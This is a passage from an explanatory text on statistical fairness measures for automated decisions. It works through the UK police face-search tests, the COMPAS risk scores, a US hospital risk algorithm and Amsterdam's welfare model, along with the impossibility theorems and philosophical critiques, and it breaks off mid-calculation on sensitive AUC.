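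The balanced classification rate also doesn't show whether mistakes help or hurt a group. Imagine a system that selects all 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 of the 50 unqualified ones. In group B it selects 12 of the 20 qualified applicants and none of the 80 unqualified ones. The balanced rate is 80% in each group, even though the system's only mistakes are selecting unqualified applicants in group A and rejecting qualified ones in group B. Plain accuracy is even more misleading here. It is 80% for group A and 92% for group B, so group B looks favoured even though the system selects only 12% of its applicants.

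Fabris and colleagues rate all three of their accuracy measures as hard to interpret. A reader can tell that a smaller gap is better, but not how serious a gap of 0.1 bits is or who suffers from it. They conclude that such measures are more useful as a goal for developers trying to improve a system than as a way to diagnose it.

### The UK police face search

Face recognition is useful for studying errors because a tester can know the right answer for every photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

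A more recent case concerns the Police National Database, which British police forces use to share intelligence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it holds about 19 million photographs taken at police stations after arrest, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month. An officer who has a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, submits it as a "probe". The software, made by Cognitec, gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

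The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of whom came from agencies for actors and extras. The rest were police cadets. The photographs included selfies, phone snapshots and mugshot-style pictures. The researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

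In 3,513 of the searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these. An auditor who measured only this would have found almost no difference between groups.

In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that go wrong:

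FPIR = searches that return someone above the threshold / all searches for people who are not in the database.

Unlike the balanced classification rate, this rate counts only one kind of error, so it shows the direction of the errors. The table gives the rate for several groups, along with the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | Right person found (all groups) |
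|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black volunteer who was not in the database was over a hundred times as likely to return a wrong person as a search for a white volunteer. This ratio is imprecise because the error rate for white volunteers is so close to zero that its standard error is as large as the rate, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Almost all of the errors for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, and an audit by ethnicity alone would have missed this difference. The rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2%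 for volunteers in their twenties compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

For the same results, the balanced classification rate hides most of the disparity because it averages the false matches with the nearly perfect correct matches. At 0.8, it is about 99.3% for white volunteers and 96.9% for Black volunteers.

The groups in the table refer to the people in the probe photographs, but a false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime committed by a stranger. Since the software mostly returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person searched for, Black women in the database bear most of the risk from searches for Black women.

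The size of that risk depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the probes had the same demographic mix as national arrests, about 69% white men and 1% Black women. White men then accounted for 29% of the wrongly returned top matches and Black women for 9%. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. This is true of the raw counts, but Black women's share of the false matches was still about nine times their share of arrests.

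### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs had known about the problem for over a year when the results came out. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council wrote in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the bias but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

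It is unclear whether the forces lost good leads or bad ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7% of the correct matches, while the police saw possible matches drop by three-quarters, so perhaps most of the lost leads were false. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, and a blurred image from a security camera will get a lower score even when the match is right, so the forces may also have lost many true matches. Settling this would require a count of how many lost matches led to the right person, which the published documents don't include.

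Raising the threshold also creates a gap between groups in how often the software finds the right person. At 0.8, it did so in about 99% of searches for each group. At 0.9, it made no false matches for any group, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Police who want both the false match rate and the correct match rate to be equal across groups cannot achieve this with this software by changing the threshold alone.

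The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* reports a share of correct matches of over 99% at the operational setting. On the laboratory's photographs, that would mean a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

Officials defend the searches by saying that a human checks every match and that a match alone is never evidence. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how many false matches the human checkers catch. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, called it disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory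 facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

An inspection that the Home Office requested has since cast doubt on the human checks. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied on one too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software.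 If that figure is for the same measure as the earlier 56%, operators now have more candidates to rule out than before the threshold changed.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and the same set of custody photographs. Its scores are on a different scale. The highest score for an incorrect match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct match was 3,981, so with any threshold between the two it made no mistakes for any group.

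Gaps appeared outside that range, but they were much smaller than those of the old software. At a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 2%, the rate was 1.5% for white volunteers and 2.4% for Black volunteers. The old software, at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 0.04% and 5.5%. When the researchers set the threshold so high that the software missed 5% of the correct matches, it found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

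These results come from a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger whose face resembles the probe. In a later test of another product, the laboratory used the rule that a small false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of stored images. If the new algorithm's true rate on 180,000 photographs were 0.01%, it would most likely produce no false matches in 3,914 searches. By the laboratory's rule, the same threshold would produce a false match in about one search in a hundred on 19 million photographs, and the test can't show how evenly those errors would fall across groups. Real probes are also often worse than the test photographs. The police inspectors found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

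That later test also shows that a finding of fairness can depend on a system's settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined software that scans passers-by in the street and alerts officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 5,700 would set off a false alert. The laboratory judged the system equitable at this setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, it judged the system not equitable because the differences were significant and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by.

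The favourable finding at 55 is based on very few errors. Even with a watchlist ten times as long, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. With three cases, almost no difference between groups could have reached statistical significance, and a test with fewer volunteers would have been even less likely to find one. The low error rate benefits everyone who walks past the camera, but it is weak evidence that the remaining errors fall equally on all groups.

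### When the target is wrong

The laboratory knew who was in each photograph, so its target was beyond dispute. Most targets are less reliable, and their biases distort accuracy measures just as they distort equal opportunity.

The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which use software to pick out patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, including each patient's score from the software. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

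The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups in the sense that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs (a form of calibration). But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, and the software's developers had used cost as a stand-in for need.

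When the researchers counted chronic illnesses instead, they found that Black patients had more of them than white patients with the same score. At the score where automatic consideration began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe high blood pressure and diabetes in Black patients at the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for a Black patient cost about $1,800 less per year than care for a white patient. The researchers attributed this partly to obstacles in getting care, such as transport and time off work, and partly to how doctors treated Black patients and how much those patients trusted their doctors.

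Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same chance of getting in. The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted cost, 14% were Black, and among the 3% with the most predicted active chronic conditions, 27% were. Working with the manufacturer, they replaced cost as the target with a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

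Even a model that forecast every patient's costs perfectly, and so had no error gap of any kind, would have sent the extra help to the wrong people. Obermeyer and his co-authors could find the bias because they had a second record of what the hospital actually cared about. That record is imperfect because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses, which is one reason the laboratory results mattered. An employer that has only its managers' ratings has no comparable record to check them against, although regression can sometimes help detect bias in a target.

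### Equality by making predictions worse

Suppose a system is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B. A developer could close the gap by reversing a randomly chosen one in eight of the decisions about group A. Most of those decisions would have been right, so accuracy for group A would drop to 80%, while the predictions for group B would be no better than before.

Philosophers call this levelling down. The objection, associated with Derek Parfit and discussed in his *Equality or Priority?* (1991), is that if inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off must be an improvement in some respect, even when nobody gains. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that the objection applies to much of the field. Many methods for enforcing fairness minimize the gap between groups regardless of how it closes,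 and the easiest way to close it is often to degrade performance for the group that had been doing better. In medicine, that could mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other. They propose that developers set a minimum level of performance for every group and improve performance for those below it.

One defence of equal error rates appeals to incentives. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed adjusting a finished system until its error rates match across groups, which can involve randomly changing decisions about the group it predicts better. They argued that this shifts the burden of poor predictions from the badly served group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to pay for better data. The argument is persuasive for a bank that loses money on each error and can gather more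 information about its customers, but much less so for a hospital, where patients are harmed by the errors until better data is available.

The objection also depends on nobody gaining, which is not always the case. If an employer has 50 places to fill and wrongly rejects more people from group A, some places will go to members of group B. One then has to judge the change as a transfer between groups. It also helps to ask whether people want the system to be accurate about them, since an unqualified applicant is better off with a system that makes mistakes.

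For developers, it is more practical to look for the cause of the gap. Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag argue in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) that error gaps often come from having too few examples of a group, or features that contain too little information about its members, and that collecting more of either can reduce the gap without a loss to anyone else. Another option is to judge a system by the error rate of its worst-served group. In the example, that rate is 20% both before and after the developer tampers with group A, so tampering does not improve the system's score. The drawback is that a system could be almost perfect for group A and stay at 80% accuracy for group B without its score getting worse.

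For these reasons, the error gap is a poor objective on its own, although Fabris and colleagues consider accuracy measures better suited to optimization than to diagnosis. The gap is still worth reporting alongside each group's error rate, so readers can see whether it closed because the higher rate fell or because the lower rate rose.

In the laboratory's results, a higher threshold reduced false matches for every group that had any, and Black women benefited most. The British police forces' complaint about the higher threshold is therefore not quite the levelling-down objection, though it sounds similar because the change made the search less useful in order to treat groups more equally. The change better protected the people in the database, but it also lost some correct matches that the police and the victims of the crimes they were investigating would have wanted to keep.

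## Why outcome and accuracy measures conflict

In the example with 200 applications, the system has the same error rates for both groups but selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. When two groups have different base rates, equal error rates lead arithmetically to unequal selection rates, and nearly always to unequal precision too.

### From error rates to selection rates

Everyone a system selects is either a qualified applicant or an unqualified one, so

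selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and for group B it gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate (equalized odds), subtracting one equation from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

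In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18 points found earlier. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true and false positive rates are equal. If the true and false positive rates are equal, a qualified applicant has no better chance than an unqualified one, as in a lottery. So when base rates differ, any system that satisfies equalized odds and does better than a lottery will fail demographic parity.

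Better predictions make this gap wider. If the true positive rate rose to 90% in both groups and the false positive rate fell to 10%, the selection rates would be 24 points apart. For the perfect system described earlier, the gap is 30 points.

Equal opportunity is less demanding because it covers only qualified applicants, and an employer can satisfy both it and demographic parity. The employer would select 16 of the 20 qualified applicants in group B, as before, and 34 of the 80 unqualified ones, for a total of 50. But the false positive rate for group B would then be 42.5%, compared with 20% for group A.

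### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts in parts of the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It relies on a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. The positive class is reoffending, so a false positive is someone the tool rates as high risk who does not reoffend.

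In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called equal precision or predictive parity. Other researchers defended the tool by showing that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

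Both sides reported correct figures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida. Precision was about equal for the two groups when the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, but error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs, including the cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

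### How precision depends on the base rate

Chouldechova traced the disagreement to an identity that links four rates. Among the people a system selects, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. One can also count the false positives as (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, and the true positives as base rate × true positive rate, both as shares of the whole group. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

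FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

For group A in the example, the false positive rate is (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, it is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2. The rates match only because group A's higher precision (80% against 50%) exactly offsets its higher base rate.

Suppose the employer also required 80% precision in group B. If it still found 80% of the qualified applicants, the identity would give a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Even if it found all of them, the rate would be only 6.25%. An unqualified member of group A would then be at least three times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of group B.

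In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica found an even larger gap, partly because COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend. (As with the pretrial data mentioned earlier, these base rates carry any bias in whom the police arrest.)

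The one exception is a system that never selects an unqualified person. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. If it also finds the same share of qualified people in each group, such as half, its precision and error rates are equal across groups. But few systems can identify any qualified person with that certainty.

A difference in false positive rates can cause harm even when precision is equal. Chouldechova considers a policy under which judges give a long sentence to everyone rated high-risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the long sentence is 12 months longer and the gap is 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive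 rate serve 2.4 months more on average. If a high-risk rating brings extra support instead of punishment, as some American probation programmes intend, the same gap might benefit that group.

### Calibration and the impossibility theorem

Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain its appeal in terms of incentives. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% chance of repayment in group A and a 50% chance in group B, a bank would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group.

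Calibrated scores can still lead to unequal precision, as Chouldechova points out, because one group's members may mostly score just above the threshold while the other group's score well above it. Scores can also be calibrated while carrying very little information about a group's members. Suppose 20 of the 100 members of group B are qualified. If an employer gave all 100 a score of 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the employer would reject all of them, including the 20 who are qualified.

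Kleinberg and his co-authors asked when a scoring system can meet three conditions at once:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of each group with a given score, the share who are positive equals that score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of people who are positive is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of people who are negative is the same in both groups.

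The two balance conditions are versions of equal error rates that apply to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The theorem holds whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negative members and y the average score of its positive members. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

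b·y + (1 − b)·x = b, which rearranges to x = b·(1 − y + x).

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. If b differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when the bracket is zero. Then x is 0 and y is 1, so every negative person scores 0 and every positive person scores 1.

Under one calibrated set of scores for the 200 applications, selected applicants in group A score 0.8 and rejected applicants score 0.2. In group B, selected applicants score 0.5 and rejected applicants score about 0.06. Qualified applicants therefore average 0.68 in group A but only 0.41 in group B, even though the system selects 80% of them in each group.

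When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help to choose between applicants. More informative scores may also meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The conflict is therefore much less severe for groups with base rates of 30% and 31% than for groups with base rates of 20% and 50%. The theorem assumes a fixed population, and some results suggest that the conflict can ease once decisions change the population.

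### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam faced a choice between these measures when it developed Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications for closer review. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag can be distressing. The city gave journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

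The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. It flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged / all | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
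| False positive share | wrongly flagged / all | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / all who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

On three of these measures, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, was higher for Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports does not say which cases these figures come from. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Those rates are similar to the rate in the past investigations on which the city trained the model, where more than half of the cases had that label. They are far above the roughly 7% of ordinary cases that caseworkers flagged. The table therefore illustrates well how the measures diverge, but it probably does not reliably show how often the model would flag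 ordinary applicants by mistake.

The city decided to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The denominator of the false positive share includes people whose applications did need investigation, so with the base rates above, equal shares would still leave a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

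The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

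The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before.

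In a pilot in mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed, so that Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

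The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected. The Dutch government's online register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The impossibility results help explain why the gap in false discovery rates grew, but not why the bias reversed in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, since far more people deserved investigation in the training data than in real life. That would explain the extra flags, but not who received them. With fewer than 1,600 applications divided among several groups, chance may also have contributed.

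### Whether narrowing one gap always widens another

The theorems show that when base rates differ, the gaps on different fairness measures cannot all be zero. Several gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports compares choosing between the measures to whack-a-mole and argues that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

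Suppose a recruiter makes the same decisions about group A as the system in the example, but in group B selects 19 of the 20 qualified applicants and 60 of the 80 unqualified ones. The employer then lets the system decide instead.

| Rate | Group A | Group B, recruiter | Group B, system | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 79% | 32% | 29 points | 18 points |
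| True positive rate | 80% | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 75% | 20% | 55 points | 0 |
| Precision | 80% | 24% | 50% | 56 points | 30 points |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 95% | 94% | 15 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy | 80% | 39% | 80% | 41 points | 0 |

Every gap in the table narrows, although the base rates are still 50% and 20%. The gap in selection rates also changes direction, so group B now has the lower rate. The gaps could all narrow because the recruiter was making many avoidable mistakes.

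The trade-off is unavoidable when nobody can improve the predictions. Starting from the results in the last column, the employer could narrow the precision gap only by letting the error rates diverge. Better predictions could narrow the gap while keeping the error rates equal. For example, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would reduce the precision gap from 30 points to 21, though the selection gap would widen to 24 points.

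The trade-off was hard to avoid in Smart Check. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would have reduced the number of them wrongly flagged. But a higher threshold usually makes flags more reliable, and flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would have grown. More informative features might have reduced both gaps. The outcome for parents got worse as a side effect of this particular reweighting. No theorem required that, and another correction might have avoided it.

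### The argument from coins

One response to the theorems is that fairness is impossible whenever base rates differ, and that the best anyone can do is choose which kind of unfairness to accept. The philosopher Brian Hedden has a different response, which is that most of the conflicting measures were never requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria, including demographic parity, equal error rates, equal precision, the balance conditions and calibration within groups. The argument has three premises:

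1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. A certain predictor of coin flips is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate every one of the eleven criteria except calibration within groups.

It follows that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

The second premise depends on the details of the case. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above one half and tails if it is below. It ignores the rooms, and the label is not a proxy for them. No other method could be expected to predict the flips as well.

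For the third premise, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, half of the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
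| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor does worse in room B because the coins there have close to even odds, and nobody can predict such coins well. The scores are calibrated because each one is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

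Hedden's argument concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to people because of the group they belong to. A fair prediction can still feed into an unjust decision, and Hedden thinks there may sometimes be good reason to change or abandon a fair predictor because of its consequences. Hedden also concedes that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness. This matters in practice because such a gap is stronger evidence in large groups than in Hedden's rooms of 20 people. If chance sorted thousands of people into two rooms, the mix of coins would almost certainly be very similar in both, so gaps this large would suggest that something other than chance had caused them.

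### People are not coins

The usual reply is that the coin case is too unlike real predictions about people. In *People are not coins*, a summary of a paper written with three colleagues, Hertweck (2023) accepts that the argument is valid but questions how far it applies. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't do the same with a borrower or a defendant, so machine learning has to predict each person's outcome from what happened to similar people. Hertweck argues that statistical criteria might still be necessary for such predictions.

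This reply works against the coin case but less well against another version, in which Hedden takes any calibrated predictor of, say, loan default and randomly assigns the borrowers to two rooms. The predictor may have been trained on data from thousands of other people, and its error rates may still differ between the rooms, but it does not treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room.

Unlike race or sex, being in room B has no history of oppression attached to it and doesn't affect a person's schooling, income or chance of arrest. A defender of equal error rates could therefore say that the requirement applies only to groups such as races and sexes. Hedden's examples don't refute that narrower requirement, but its defenders have to explain why unequal error rates are unfair in themselves for those groups, and not just a sign of unfairness elsewhere.

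### What a calibrated score tells us about a person

Other critics question whether calibration deserves its special status. Its defenders often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others.

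Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, 80% have the predicted outcome whether they are white or Black, and whether they are 20 or 35, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women. A judge can't tell from calibration by race which of these rates to use for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

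Adding more groups helps, and some researchers try to calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once. But Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

This problem doesn't arise in the coin case because the label gives the true chance and no other fact about the person would improve the prediction, which isn't guaranteed for real scores. Hu's objection therefore weakens the main reason for preferring calibration, but it doesn't strengthen the case for equal error rates. Hu argues that the same problem arises for other group measures when people use them to judge whether individuals are treated fairly.

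Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. They compare two hypothetical uses of predictions. Providing scores that are not equally calibrated across groups amounts to discrimination in one, a recommendation system, but not in the other, because the quality of the scores affects the people concerned differently. If they are right, an argument for calibration in one setting may not apply in another.

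### Weaker criteria that can hold together

Requiring less than full calibration may also avoid the theorem. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a quarter of a group reoffends but every member has a score above 0.25, the predictor overestimates the group's risk and fails Spanning.

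Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one group has three people and the other has four, and two people in each group are positive. The base rates are therefore two-thirds and one-half. The predictor gives a score of 1 to one positive person in each group and 0 to everyone else, so both groups have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero. Precision is 100% in both groups, a case in which Chouldechova's identity allows equal error rates despite different base rates.

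Weakening calibration does not always remove its conflict with equalized odds. Base rate tracking, one weaker version, requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. It conflicts with equalized odds in the same circumstances as calibration does.

Spanning can be met together with equalized odds because it is a weak requirement. Any yes-or-no system that selects some members of each group and rejects others satisfies it, if its decisions are treated as scores of 1 and 0. The system in the example with 200 applications therefore satisfies both criteria despite its 30-point gap in precision, so Spanning would not help an employer who is worried about that gap. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that Spanning is weak and do not claim that it is enough for fairness, even together with equalized odds.

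## Process fairness: proxies and the grounds of a decision

Process fairness concerns how a system reaches its decisions. Two employers could reject the same applicants, one because they did badly on a test of the work and the other because of where they live. Every rate in the confusion matrix would be the same for both employers, so no outcome or accuracy measure based on those rates could differ between them.

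Researchers use the term "process fairness" for three different questions. Does an applicant's file reveal their sex, ethnicity or another sensitive attribute? Does the decision rule use that information? Do people accept the grounds for the decision? The answers can differ. For example, a file with a photograph usually reveals an applicant's sex. An employer who chose by lottery would not use that information, but many applicants would still object to losing a job that way.

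### Measuring how much a file reveals

The simplest precaution against discrimination is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, point out that other features can still act as proxies for it. A postcode, for example, partly reveals ethnicity where people of different ethnicities tend to live in different places.

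Sensitive AUC (sAUC) measures how much of this information is left. The auditor takes the files of people whose group she knows and deletes the attribute. She trains a classifier on some of the files to guess each person's group from everything else, then uses it to score how likely each person in the remaining files is to belong to group B. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen member of group B has a higher score than a randomly chosen member of group A, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if every member of group B scores higher than every member of group A.

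Suppose the file shows only whether an applicant lives in a certain postcode, and that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live there. The classifier will give residents the higher score. If we draw one person from each group, the chance that only the member of group B lives there is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie if both live there (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) or if neither does (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). So

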